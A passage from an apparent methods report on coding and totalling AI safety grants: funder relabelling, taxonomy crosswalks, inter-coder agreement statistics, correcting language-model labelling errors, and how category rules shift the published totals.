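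Comparing a grant's label with the last line of its description is an easy way to find labels that may have changed, but a mismatch doesn't prove that they did. The older copy of the list has Jérémy Scheurer's $110,000 grant under AI risks, while the description lists it under community growth. Open Philanthropy may have moved the grant, or the two fields may have differed from the start.

The split also affects which funds an analyst should add up. For its 2025 figure, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* used grants from both the AI fund and the opportunities fund, which is reasonable because either fund may pay for AI field-building. But if an analyst compares that figure with an earlier total for the AI label alone, only the later figure will include capacity building. It is safer to compare the combined total for the two old areas with the combined total for the two new funds. These totals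 include some work unrelated to AI, and the comparison is still imperfect if the opportunities fund takes on work that neither old area covered.

The AI area's total was just over $370 million in May 2024, according to Open Philanthropy, and grew by about $80 million over the next year. Capacity building grew by about $90 million from spring 2024 to May 2025. These growth figures are approximate because the totals are rounded, but an analyst who followed only the AI label would have missed roughly half of the combined growth.

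In 2026 EA Funds announced that the LTFF would wind down, after more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and that a Transformative AI Fund would start with a new team. It described the overlap in scope as "substantial, but not exact". A chart by funder should show the two funds as separate lines, because a single line would treat the change as a renaming. A chart by topic should code each fund's grants separately.

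### When researchers rename their work

Reward modelling is a way to train an AI system on human judgements. People compare pairs of the system's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which they prefer. The system then learns by trial and error to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at DeepMind set out an agenda under the name "reward modelling" in 2018. By the time OpenAI used the method to train the InstructGPT language models in 2022, it was usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

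A taxonomy with a separate category for each name would show reward modelling disappearing while RLHF grew from zero. Searching the grant texts for both names can still miss relevant grants, because funders use their own terms. In its 2022 record for deep-learning projects, Open Philanthropy called one research direction "techniques for enhancing human feedback", which contains neither name.

The two names also cover slightly different work. The 2018 agenda included using AI to help people judge outputs that are too complicated to judge alone, which many coders would now call scalable oversight. Some newer methods train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, but coders often group them with RLHF. Combining the two categories gives a better trend than keeping them separate, but the analyst should say what the combined category includes.

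A later taxonomy may have no category for reward modelling or RLHF. Arb Research files a 2025 paper on RLHF under "Iterative alignment", a heading for work that nudges models by optimising their outputs. It files a benchmark for reward models under steering, which covers methods that adjust a model's behaviour while it runs. The same line of work could therefore be coded as reward modelling in 2019, RLHF in 2022 and iterative alignment in 2025.

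Some of the fall in grants for reward modelling may still be real. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 full-time researchers work on iterative alignment, funded by most of the industry. Donors have a good reason to stop funding a method once companies pay for it because their products need it. An analyst can distinguish a real fall from a change of label by checking whether earlier grantees still receive money for similar work.

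#### New headings in the *Shallow Review*

In 2024 the *Shallow Review* divided research at the top level into "control" and "understanding". In 2025 it changed these categories to "black-box" work, which mostly deals with a model's inputs and outputs, and "white-box" work, which uses the model's internals. According to *Methodology*, the change was meant to accommodate shifts in the field.

Neither new heading matches an old one. The 2025 review describes black-box safety as work to "understand and control current model behaviour", which covers both old headings. Individual agendas can also include both black-box and white-box work. Unlearning, for example, is an attempt to remove dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model. It is in the black-box section, although the review lists 8 of its 18 outputs as mostly white-box and only 5 as mostly black-box. A coder who used the section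 headings as categories would label all unlearning grants as black-box work.

Evaluations had become so large that the review gave them a top-level section. In a chart of top-level headings, evaluations would appear to begin in 2025, even though the 2024 review had guessed their funding at tens of millions of dollars. The team also split and merged many smaller agendas and defined them more by type of solution and less by the people leading them. This probably makes the categories more useful for comparing ideas, but it makes grants harder to code because fewer agendas now match a single group.

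The team tried using AI to revise the taxonomy from the papers and wasn't happy with the results, so the categories reflect the judgement of the people who wrote them. The team describes the taxonomy as specific to the year and expects to adapt it again. Anyone who codes grants with it should therefore record the edition, and shouldn't compare totals from two editions without recoding the grants.

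### Building a crosswalk

Repairs are much easier if the analyst has kept old copies of the list. DataHub has one saved copy of Open Philanthropy's list, and its to-do list includes automatic downloads once a quarter. Quarterly copies would date a relabelling to within three months. Each copy needs its date in the file name, and the analyst should never overwrite an earlier one.

The analyst needs both older and newer copies of the data, because newer copies are often better in other ways. The copy from early 2025 gives no amount for a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity. By July 2025 Open Philanthropy had filled in $1,650,000. The analyst should take the amount from the newer copy and keep the labels from both.

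The dataset should have separate columns for the funder's label, the date of the copy it came from, the analyst's own code, and the version of the taxonomy behind that code. If the funder renames a category, only the first two columns change. If the analyst revises the taxonomy, the funder's label stays the same. With a single "category" column, nobody can later tell whether the funder or the analyst made a change.

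Changing the taxonomy can cause problems. In an invented example, a funder pays for five projects and renews all of them for the same amount in the second year. The analyst codes the first year under an old taxonomy and the second under a new one.

| Project | Amount each year | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rewards from comparisons | $3.0 million | Reward modelling | RLHF |
| Training chatbots on people's ratings | $1.0 million | Reward modelling | RLHF |
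| Helping people judge long answers | $2.5 million | Reward modelling | Scalable oversight |
| Testing reward models for errors | $1.5 million | Reward modelling | Evaluations |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | $2.0 million | Evaluations | Evaluations |

Every project received the same amount as the year before, but the chart shows large shifts because the category labels changed. The analyst knows that RLHF is the new name for reward modelling and joins the two lines, which produces a fall from $8 million to $4 million. Evaluations rise from $2 million to $3.5 million, or 75 per cent, and scalable oversight appears with $2.5 million. A reader might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the funder had lost faith in human feedback and turned to testing.

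The crosswalk for reward modelling has three rows, because the old category leads to three new ones:

| Old category | New category | Amount | Share of old category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | RLHF | $4.0 million | 50% |
| Reward modelling | Scalable oversight | $2.5 million | 31.25% |
| Reward modelling | Evaluations | $1.5 million | 18.75% |
| Evaluations | Evaluations | $2.0 million | 100% |

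With these shares, the analyst can convert an old total into the new categories:

N_k = Σ_j (s_jk × O_j)

O_j is the total for old category j, s_jk is the share of its money that belongs in new category k, and N_k is the estimated total for the new category. The shares for each old category must add up to 1, or the conversion will create or lose money. Suppose that in some earlier year reward modelling received $6 million and evaluations $1 million. The estimates are then $3 million for RLHF, $1.875 million for scalable oversight and $2.125 million for evaluations, which still add up to $7 million.

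The formula assumes the old category had the same mix of projects every year. If all $6 million went to learning rewards from comparisons, the correct figure for RLHF is $6 million, and the crosswalk has halved it. Recoding the old grants one by one, starting with the largest, avoids this error, so it's the better method when the records still exist, and shares are for cases where only a published total is left.

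If the old descriptions are too vague to recode, the analyst can merge categories until both taxonomies have the same boundaries. In the example, a single category for human feedback, oversight and evaluations would stay at $10 million, but the chart would no longer show funding for each of the three.

#### An overlap year

Whichever method the analyst uses, they need to code at least one year under both taxonomies. In the example, that is the second year, when grants total $8 million for reward modelling under the old rules and $4 million for RLHF under the new ones. The change of rules alone accounts for the $4 million gap.

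Suppose RLHF then receives $6 million in the third year. Without correction, the series runs $8 million, $4 million, $6 million, and funding appears to fall by 25 per cent over the period. Using the overlap year, the analyst can see that funding was flat from the first year to the second under the old rules and grew by 50 per cent from the second to the third under the new ones. The chart should show both values for the second year, with a visible gap in the line.

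Halving the first year's figure closes the gap, giving $4 million, $4 million and $6 million, but it relies on the same assumption about a constant mix as the crosswalk. Testing that assumption takes at least two years coded both ways. If the ratio between the old and new totals changes a lot from one year to the next, the analyst shouldn't use a fixed ratio for the rest.

### Present-day or period categories?

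An analyst recoding old grants has to decide whether to give a 2018 grant a category from 2018 or a current one. Current categories allow comparisons across the whole period. They also help answer the question funders ask most often, which is how much money has already gone into the kind of work they are considering.

Coding old grants with present-day categories can make donors appear to have funded ideas that nobody had yet proposed, as with Redwood's early grants and AI control. The coder can prevent the worst of these errors by applying today's definitions only to the work that the grant paid for at the time, and ignoring what the grantee became famous for later. Under this rule, a 2018 grant for learning from human comparisons can count as RLHF, because the work fits the definition whatever it was called at the time.

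Present-day taxonomies mostly consist of agendas that survived. The *Shallow Review* moves inactive agendas to a section called "Graveyard", which is sensible in a guide to current research. But if a funder gave $5 million each to two agendas in 2018 and one is now inactive, a taxonomy of active agendas would put one grant in a named category and the other under "other". A reader who skips "other" would think the funder backed only the agenda that lasted. Analysts who use present-day categories should therefore add a separate category for each inactive agenda.

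The totals also change whenever the taxonomy does. If analysts recoded every old grant for each edition of the *Shallow Review*, the 2022 total for interpretability could be different each time. Period categories don't have this problem, because a label recorded in 2022 stays as it is. They are also better evidence of what funders believed they were paying for. But a series of them soon becomes unreadable, because the categories last two or three years and overlap in ways that only a specialist would know.

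For a chart that covers more than a few years, present-day categories usually work better, as long as the analyst recodes the individual grants and publishes the date of the taxonomy. To find out whether donors changed their minds, the analyst should use the categories that existed when each grant was made, since a donor in 2018 couldn't have rejected a category that didn't exist yet. The dataset can include both with one extra column.

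Many grants will get the same code under the old and current categories. Open Philanthropy's support for the Safe AI Forum's policy work, for example, would have counted as governance in 2018 and still does. The choice of categories matters most for technical research, where names and boundaries change faster.

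## Do coders agree? Double coding and language models

Two analysts who use the same taxonomy can still publish different totals, because each has to interpret the grant texts. To find out how much the results depend on the coder, an analyst asks a second person to code the same sample of grants with the same codebook. The two must work independently, because their agreement will look better than it is if the second coder can see the first one's codes or if they discuss hard cases before recording their codes.

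The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of grants to which both coders gave the same code. In this invented example, two coders each sort 100 grants into three categories:

| | B: interpretability | B: evaluations | B: governance | Coder A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretability | 30 | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| A: evaluations | 6 | 22 | 2 | 30 |
| A: governance | 4 | 0 | 26 | 30 |
| Coder B's total | 40 | 30 | 30 | 100 |

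The coders agree on the 78 grants along the diagonal (30 + 22 + 26), so raw agreement is 78 per cent. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Both coders chose interpretability for 40 per cent of the grants. If they had assigned codes at random at that rate, they would both have chosen it for 16 per cent of grants (0.4 × 0.4). Evaluations and governance add 9 per cent each, which makes the expected agreement 34 per cent.

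Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the table, kappa is (0.78 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means the coders agree on everything, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would produce. With only 100 grants, any value between about 0.54 and 0.79 is consistent with the result.

The table is often more useful than kappa. Fourteen of the 22 disagreements are between interpretability and evaluations, so the codebook probably needs a clearer rule for work that involves both. Comparing totals is a poor test of agreement. Both coders report 40, 30 and 30 grants, although they disagree about more than a fifth of the list.

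Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of coders, and it still works when some codes are missing:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If three coders share a list and only two of them code some of the grants, alpha compares the pairs of codes that exist for each grant. It ignores grants with only one code. For the invented table, alpha is also 0.67. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on values of 0.8 or more and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

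The analyst should treat "unclear" as a code, not as missing data. If one coder marks a grant "unclear" and the other marks it "interpretability", they disagree. Dropping such grants would raise alpha by removing the hardest cases.

Raw agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a study of bias in how language models allocate money, had two models label 3,000 fundraising campaigns. They agreed 97.0 per cent of the time on whether the text contained a "redemption" signal, but kappa was only 0.40. Hardly any campaigns had the signal, so the models would have agreed about 95 per cent of the time by chance. If they used the label equally often, each applied it to about 77 campaigns, and only about 32 of those were the same. Two coders looking for agent foundations grants in a long list could likewise have very high raw agreement but little overlap in the grants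 they found.

### Agreement about money

Kappa weights a $900 travel grant and a $20 million general-support grant equally. To measure agreement about money, the analyst fills the table with dollar amounts instead of grant counts. Suppose the 100 invented grants total $50 million. Of the eight grants that coder A put under interpretability and coder B put under evaluations, two are general-support grants of $12 million each. Every other disputed grant is worth $300,000.

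| | B: interpretability | B: evaluations | B: governance | Coder A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: interpretability | $8.0m | $25.8m | $0.6m | $34.4m |
| A: evaluations | $1.8m | $5.0m | $0.6m | $7.4m |
| A: governance | $1.2m | $0 | $7.0m | $8.2m |
| Coder B's total | $11.0m | $30.8m | $8.2m | $50.0m |

The coders still agree on 78 per cent of the grants, but on only 40 per cent of the money. Kappa falls from 0.67 to 0.18. Coder A would report more than three times as much interpretability funding as coder B, although both counted 40 interpretability grants. Without the two large grants, they would agree on 77 per cent of the remaining money.

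Real lists contain grants like these. The $23,648,000 general-support grant to MATS is nearly as large as the two invented grants combined, and careful coders could disagree about whether it is field-building or research. A sample for double coding should therefore include all the largest grants and a random selection of the rest.

When coders can divide a grant among categories, the analyst can count the part on which they overlap. With the grant amounts a_i and the weights w_ik from the formula for category totals, where i is the grant and k the category, the measure is:

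dollar agreement = Σ_i [a_i × Σ_k min(A's w_ik, B's w_ik)] / Σ_i a_i

If one coder assigns all of a $12 million grant to interpretability and the other splits it evenly between interpretability and evaluations, they agree on $6 million of it.

### Has anyone double-coded AI safety grants?

None of the codings of AI safety grants discussed above appears to have been double coded. One analyst did the October 2024 coding of Open Philanthropy's grants, for example. A double coding may still exist, since there was no systematic search for one.

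The 2025 *Shallow Review* got outside checks on its sorting of papers. According to *Methodology*, the team asked 10 friends in AI safety to review the draft, then asked 50 technical researchers to look quickly at the parts they knew best. This is a good way to catch mistakes, but the reviewers saw the team's categories before forming their own opinions, so their comments can't show how often independent coders would agree.

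The closest evidence comes from American tax filings. Foundations and grant-making charities report each grant with a short purpose, such as "General support" or "Cancer research", and estimating how much money universities receive for research requires interpreting those words. For *Counting Under Disagreement*, a preprint from the company Ascendr, Koomullil (2026) had three people independently code 651 of these texts using the same codebook.

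The three readers gave the same answer to "research or not?" on 77 per cent of the texts, with kappas of 0.51 to 0.64 for each pair. Weighting by money raised their agreement to 91 per cent, whereas in the invented table it lowers agreement. Some of the largest sums had descriptions that were easy to code. For instance, the single word "Education" covered $13.9 billion, and all three readers coded it as not research. In AI safety, weighting by money could easily lower agreement, because many of the largest grants are general support.

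Agreement was much worse when "unclear" counted as a separate answer, with all three readers agreeing on only half of the texts. One reader used "unclear" for 16 per cent of the texts and another for 25 per cent. Some weeks later, the first reader recoded 150 texts without seeing the earlier codes and gave the same answer on 75 per cent. A coder working alone on AI safety grants could run the same recoding test.

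The readers agreed about 91 per cent of the money, but the grants in question were worth $102.2 billion, so they disagreed about roughly $9 billion. The final estimate for research was only $13.49 billion, and it varied by up to $3.93 billion depending on the reader. Most AI safety agendas are also small categories, so their totals can be very uncertain even when coders agree about most of the money.

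The three readers then met to settle the 152 texts they had split on. Their decisions were unanimous but often differed from what a majority vote would have given. On 84 of the texts only one reader had originally said "research", and the group chose "research" for 46 of them. The final codes were closest to those of the reader who had called the most texts research. Nobody recorded the reasons, so there is no way to tell whether that reader had judged the texts correctly or had simply persuaded the other two.

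Agreement of any kind shows only that coders are consistent. Two coders who relied on MIRI's old reputation might both wrongly put its 2025 grant under agent foundations.

### Recoding climate aid

Under the OECD's system, governments that give foreign aid label projects by whether helping poorer countries adapt to climate change is a "principal" objective, a "significant" one, or not an objective at all. In *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017) reread the titles and descriptions of all 5,200 projects that donors had labelled as adaptation for 2012.

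| Adaptation objective | Donors' labels | Recoding |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 1,393 | 874 |
| Significant | 3,807 | 443 |
| None | 0 | 3,444 |
| Too little information | 0 | 439 |

The recoding upheld the labels on only a quarter of the projects. By value, it upheld $2.35 billion, or 23 per cent, of the $10.1 billion donors had claimed. The rejected projects include the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. Eight of the ten most expensive projects had too strong a label or should have had none.

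Part of the gap may arise because donors and researchers had different evidence. Weikmans and colleagues acknowledge that donors sometimes knew more about a project than they wrote in its public description. The team counted a project only if its title or description made the adaptation aim clear, whereas the OECD requires donors to state the aim explicitly in the project's documentation, which can be much longer. The team also had resources for only one round of coding, so nobody knows how many of the 3,444 rejections a second coder would have confirmed.

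Earlier recodings rejected 60 to 70 per cent of the projects they examined, so the 2012 result is unlikely to be due only to one team's strictness. But these studies also relied on short public descriptions, and one shares an author with the 2012 recoding, so they could all have the same bias.

Governments also have a reason to apply the label generously, since they want to show they are acting on climate change. Devpolicy's *Assessing Australia’s climate adaptation aid* describes an abrupt rise from 2019 in the share of Australian aid projects labelled as adaptation. Nobody audits these reports, so an analyst who relied on the labels would record a surge in adaptation aid without knowing whether the projects had changed.

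Toetzke, Stünzi and Egli (2022) used a text classifier for the same kind of problem in *Consistent and replicable estimation of bilateral climate finance*. According to Climate Change AI's summary of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Track International Climate Finance* (2022), they trained the classifier on 1,500 projects and applied it to 2.7 million project descriptions from 2000 to 2019. It identified about 80,000 climate projects worth $80 billion. For 2016 to 2019, its total was about 64 per cent below the donors' own total.

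The classifier applied the same criteria to every description, which donors hadn't done, but it couldn't use facts missing from the text. A water project, for example, is more relevant to adaptation in a region with frequent droughts, which the description may not mention. The hand recoding and the classifier both suggest that donors claim too much, although their percentages aren't directly comparable because the classifier also covered projects to reduce emissions.

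Anyone coding AI safety grants should expect the same problem with short texts. A rule that requires explicit evidence of a topic will produce lower totals for recent grants, because they lack the summaries that Open Philanthropy wrote until mid-2025.

### Keyword rules, classifiers and language models

The simplest way to automate coding is to search for keywords. Weikmans and colleagues report that in 2012 Junghans and Harmeling searched for 49 keywords in 6,107 aid projects labelled as adaptation. They found at least one keyword in 3,363 projects, but when they read those by hand, they found that 37 per cent had no explicit link to adaptation. The search could also miss projects that described adaptation in other words.

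Both kinds of error are easy to find in AI safety. A search for "interpretability" misses Open Philanthropy's record for Timaeus if the description mentions only singular learning theory. A search for "evaluation" finds the $1,610,178 general-support grant to SeedAI, which works on policy for AI testing and evaluation, and would put the full amount in the wrong category. Keywords are still useful for finding grants to read, as long as a person assigns the codes.

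A trained classifier learns from examples that people have already coded, so it can pick up wording that nobody thought to put in a keyword list. It makes most sense for very large datasets. *How can we measure the evolution of health research?* describes a study that used this method on more than 26,000 health projects. AI safety has far fewer grants, with about 4,500 in the Trace database. Hand-coding 1,500 examples, as the climate study did, would already cover a third of them, so an analyst might as well code the rest by hand.

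An analyst can use a language model without a training set, by giving it the codebook and a grant text and asking for a code. *An Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in NIH-Funded Research* uses language models, with people checking the work, to classify 58,746 projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

The *Shallow Review* team used a language model to filter and sort its links in 2025, with mixed results. *Methodology* reports that the model's work had "systematic omissions", so people had to reclassify the links by hand. Neither a language model nor automatic clustering produced a good taxonomy.

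The team gives no error rates, and it was sorting papers, which contain much more text than grant records. Still, its experience suggests a weakness in the usual safeguard of having a person check the output. Someone who reads only the links the model kept can catch wrong categories but will miss relevant links it rejected. An analyst who uses a model to decide which grants count as AI safety should also check a random sample of the grants it rejects.

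#### How the choice of model changes the result

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often machine labels lead researchers to the wrong conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They used 18 language models and several prompts for each task.

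They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, each comparing two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos. They checked whether each difference was statistically significant, meaning larger than chance would easily produce, first with human labels and then with the machine's. They counted a conclusion as wrong if only one of the two tests was significant, or if both were significant but in opposite directions.

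The best models gave the wrong conclusion about 31 per cent of the time, and the smallest about half the time. Random labels would have given the wrong conclusion about 53 per cent of the time. The models missed real differences more often than they reported false ones. Even some tasks with an accuracy score above 0.93 (out of 1) led to wrong conclusions more than half the time.

A question such as "did evaluations receive a larger share of grants in 2025 than in 2022?" is a comparison of this kind. An analyst who tried several prompts and published the clearest trend could mislead readers without meaning to. For 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where human labels showed no significant difference, Baumann and colleagues found at least one combination of model and prompt that did show one. The analyst should therefore choose the model and prompt before calculating any totals, and publish the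 results of every combination they try.

The 31 per cent figure probably overstates the risk for an analyst today. The best models in the study were from GPT-4o's generation, which is now old. Statistical significance is also a strict test, because a few changed labels can push a borderline result over the threshold while hardly changing the total. But the tests gave every text equal weight, whereas one wrong code on a large grant can change a dollar total by millions.

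Koomullil's study used newer models on real grant texts. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini disagreed with one another on 20 per cent of the texts, which accounted for 11 per cent of the money. Judged against the codes agreed by the three human readers, the models were wrong about whether a text described research in 11 to 14 per cent of the sample, and a much simpler rule-based classifier was wrong in 14 per cent. The language models were therefore only slightly better than fixed rules at answering a yes-or-no question about a short phrase. Choosing among a dozen research agendas is harder, and the gap between the models and fixed rules could be larger there.

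#### Several models are not several coders

Using a second model as the second coder costs almost nothing, but models tend to make the same mistakes. All three of Koomullil's language models were wrong on 25 of the 651 texts. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on only one or two. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), which classifies instructions that programmers write for AI coding tools, reports a similar pattern, with a kappa of 0.67 to 0.80 between models but 0.46 to 0.52 between models and people.

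An analyst who had three models code the grants and found a kappa of 0.75 would therefore know little about whether the codes were right. Disagreement between models is still useful for finding hard cases. A person should review these grants first, along with the largest grants, regardless of how the models coded them.

### Correcting a machine's totals

If a person codes a random sample by hand, the analyst can estimate the machine's error rates and correct its total. Two rates matter for each category. Sensitivity is the share of grants truly in the category that the machine puts there, and specificity is the share of all other grants that it correctly leaves out. The machine's figure for a category is then:

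observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The first part of the sum comes from grants that belong in the category, and the second from grants the machine added by mistake. Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a model codes 2,000 grants and puts 360 of them, or 18 per cent, under evaluations. A person codes a random 300 by hand and finds 30 evaluations grants. The model had found 27 of those 30, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It had correctly left out 243 of the other 270, so its specificity is also 0.90. The true share is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1), or 10 per cent.

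The model coded nine grants in ten correctly but overstated the evaluations category by 80 per cent. Evaluations grants were rare, so a small error rate among the many other grants added as many false entries to the category as there were true ones. Other rare categories, such as agent foundations, would have the same problem.

The corrected figure is uncertain. The true share would be about 13 per cent if specificity were 0.93 and about 6 per cent if it were 0.87, and a sample of 300 is too small to rule out either. The formula also assumes that the error rates hold for the whole list, so an analyst who checks only grants from before mid-2025, when most had descriptions, can't use those rates to correct later ones.

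For dollar totals, it is better to correct the money directly:

1. Code every large grant by hand, for example all those above $1 million.
2. Let the model code the rest, and add up its total for the category.
3. Code a random tenth of the smaller grants by hand, and find how many dollars the model put in the category by mistake and how many it missed.
4. Multiply the net error by ten and correct the model's total.

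Suppose the large grants include $150 million for evaluations, and the model classifies another $60 million of the smaller grants as evaluations. In the hand-coded tenth of the smaller grants, the model wrongly included $1.0 million and missed $0.2 million, a net overcount of $0.8 million. Multiplying by ten gives an estimated overcount of $8 million for all the smaller grants. Their corrected total is therefore $52 million, and evaluations received about $202 million altogether.

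Koomullil used a more elaborate version of this method, in which larger sums were more likely to be selected. Eight ways of using the machine codes gave totals from $12.5 billion to $15.0 billion before correction. After correction, the totals were within $0.4 billion of one another, so the choice among the eight hardly mattered.

The estimate depended much more on who had coded the sample by hand. With only the first reader's codes, it was $11.29 billion, $2.20 billion less than with the codes the three readers later agreed on. The correction adjusts a model's total to match a human coder's judgement, including that coder's mistakes. An analyst with one careful hand-coded sample and one model would probably gain more from adding a second human coder than from adding a second model.

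## How far the totals move under other taxonomies and rules

Two coders who agreed about every grant could still publish different totals if they worked under different rules. An analyst can measure this difference by changing one rule in a published coding and recalculating the totals from the same records and amounts. Neither the funders nor the original analysts have checked the recalculated figures for AI safety.

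### Evaluations in Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants

The October 2024 coding classified 68 per cent of $28 million, or $19.04 million, as evaluations. It excluded the field-building grants that Open Philanthropy filed under capacity building. Including about $10 million of those grants would lower the evaluations share to half, and including $20 million would lower it to 40 per cent.

The funder's own totals for 2024, about $50 million for technical safety and $168 million with security and field-building, give a rough idea of how much there was to add. The share also depends on what the $22 million missing from the coding paid for:

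| Grants included | None of the $22m for evaluations | 68% for evaluations | All for evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, about $50m | 38% | 68% | 82% |
| Technical safety, security and field-building, $168m | 11% | 20% | 24% |

The shares in the second row may be too low, because they are calculated as if none of the remaining $118 million paid for evaluations. Still, the 68 per cent figure is reasonable only for technical research grants. It greatly overstates the share of the funder's wider AI safety money that went to evaluations.

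The definition of direct safety work matters just as much. Evaluations received 68 per cent of the $28 million, so at least that share went to direct work if evaluations count, and at most 32 per cent did if they don't. The definition therefore determines whether most of the money went to direct work or to something more like an investment in later safety.

The decline since 2022 depends less on the coding rules. Grants outside evaluations came to $62.1 million in 2022, so the total with evaluations was at least that much. The $28 million for 2024 covers ten months, which is equivalent to $33.6 million over twelve, a fall of at least 46 per cent. Using the funder's own 2024 figure of $50 million, the fall is at least 19 per cent. Both are much smaller than the published 82.6 per cent, but funding still fell. Adding field-building could change that, and testing it would require a 2022 total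 with the same scope as the $168 million.

### Where to put the government institutes

In the 2026 event dataset, the £100 million row for the British institute, coded as field-building, determines which track is the largest. These are the totals under four treatments of the government bodies that test AI models:

| Treatment | Field-building | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| As the compiler coded them | $326.1m | $96.7m |
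| British row split evenly | $263.6m | $159.2m |
| British row moved to evaluations | $201.1m | $221.7m |
| All five bodies under field-building | $402.1m | $20.7m |

Only the last two rows are consistent, because they treat the British institute the same way as the Canadian, Australian, American and EU bodies. They also give the most extreme results. Evaluations receive 33 per cent of the coded money in one and 3 per cent in the other, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

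Evaluations overtake field-building only if at least 92 per cent of the British money moves. An analyst who assigned a quarter of the row to field-building, because the institute does some, would therefore keep the compiler's order. The exchange rate hardly matters, since moving the whole row reverses the order at any rate above about $1.04 to the pound.

The trend in evaluations funding also depends on how the British government's £100 million is coded. The compiler found no itemised money for evaluations before 2024 and nearly $97 million since, almost all of it in 2024 and 2025. The government announced its funding in 2023, so if it is coded as evaluations, the total starts at $125 million that year and then averages less than $50 million a year, which turns a sudden rise into a fall. Both patterns are partly due to entering multi-year budgets under one date.

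Replacing Open Philanthropy's itemised rows with the compiler's yearly totals for that funder raises the total for all funders by $127.7 million but lowers the government share only from 44 to 38 per cent.

### Ten grants under three taxonomies

To test the categories themselves, rather than the placement of one row, an analyst can code the same grants under several taxonomies. Three taxonomies from 2025 are suitable. Because they date from the same year, changes in the field can't explain the differences between them.

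Arb Research built its taxonomy for a survey of technical research, and left out policy, AI rights and general tests of AI capabilities. A postdoctoral researcher drew up a second taxonomy, with 31 topics under eight headings, and warned that it probably favours the areas they know best. The third, from Open Philanthropy's call for proposals, lists 21 research areas in five categories. Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million on that call over five months.

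| Grant | Amount | Survey's tree | Postdoc's taxonomy | Funder's call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI, interpretability | $2,642,273 | White-box safety | Interpretability | Model transparency |
| Timaeus, singular learning theory | $1,557,000 | White-box safety | Interpretability | Trust from first principles |
| Safe AI Forum, AI policy | $1,167,513 | None | Societal impact | None |
| Northeastern University, interpretability | $1,095,017 | White-box safety | Interpretability | Model transparency |
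| METR, tests of AI models | $548,000 | Evaluations | Evaluations | None |
| Three grants for scalable oversight | $300,000 | Make AI solve it | Scalable oversight | Sophisticated misbehaviour |
| Mila, AI consciousness | $237,931 | None | None | None |
| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | $70,000 | None | Evaluations | None |

A second coder might well change some of these codes. Timaeus is the most doubtful, as it was under the five common categories, and scalable oversight fits the funder's list only loosely. With the codes in the table, the ten grants add up like this:

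| | Survey's tree | Postdoc's taxonomy | Funder's call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | $5.29m | $5.29m | $3.74m |
| Evaluations | $0.55m | $0.62m | $0 |
| No suitable category | $1.48m | $0.24m | $2.02m |
| Interpretability's share of money with a category | 86% | 72% | 67% |

(Interpretability's share is high because the sample includes several large grants whose records name it. The figures say nothing about what funders support overall.)

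Interpretability gets the same $5.29 million in the first two columns, but its share differs by 14 percentage points. Most of that gap comes from the Safe AI Forum's policy grant, which fits a category in the postdoc's taxonomy but none in the survey's tree. The lower total in the last column comes entirely from Timaeus. Analysts who publish shares should therefore also publish the total they divided by, including the money that fits no category.

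Evaluations are missing from the last column because the funder wrote its list to attract particular proposals. The list includes "control evaluations", which test methods of AI control, under adversarial machine learning, but it has no area for general capability tests. Grants from the call for proposals should be easy to code with this list, but it is a poor choice for the funder's other grants.

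Arb Research files unlearning under black-box safety, the postdoc groups it with interpretability, and Open Philanthropy groups it with adversarial machine learning. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 full-time researchers work on it. At $100,000 each, they would cost $1 million to $5 million a year, so a broad heading could gain or lose that much depending on the taxonomy.

### Four ways to count the same aid

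No one seems to have published a full comparison of this kind for AI safety, but researchers who track foreign aid have. *Tracking aid for global health goals* (Pitt, Grollman and colleagues, 2018) compares four methods of estimating aid for reproductive, maternal, newborn and child health. All four rely mainly or entirely on the OECD's database, in which donors describe each payment and give it a single purpose code.

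| Method | How it identifies the relevant money | Estimate for 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown to 2015, a research collaboration | Analysts read every record and count a share of its value | $13.1bn |
| Muskoka, devised by the G8 governments | A fixed percentage for each purpose code | $12.9bn |
| Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre | Keywords and purpose codes, counting only money explicitly aimed at these groups | $10.8bn |
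| OECD policy marker | Donors score their own records | $2.0bn |

The marker's estimate is so low mainly because half of the donors didn't use it consistently. Britain, which provided about 10 per cent of the aid by the Countdown and Muskoka methods, didn't use it at all. An analyst who relies on funders' own labels for AI safety grants could undercount them for the same reason.

The other three estimates differ more in what they count than in their published totals. When Pitt and colleagues applied all three sets of rules to one dataset, Muskoka's rules counted 12 per cent less money as relevant than Countdown's did, and IHME's counted 65 per cent less. IHME's published total was only 18 per cent below Countdown's because IHME also used other data sources and adjusted for inflation, exchange rates and missing reports in its own way, which happened to offset much of the effect of its narrow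 definition.

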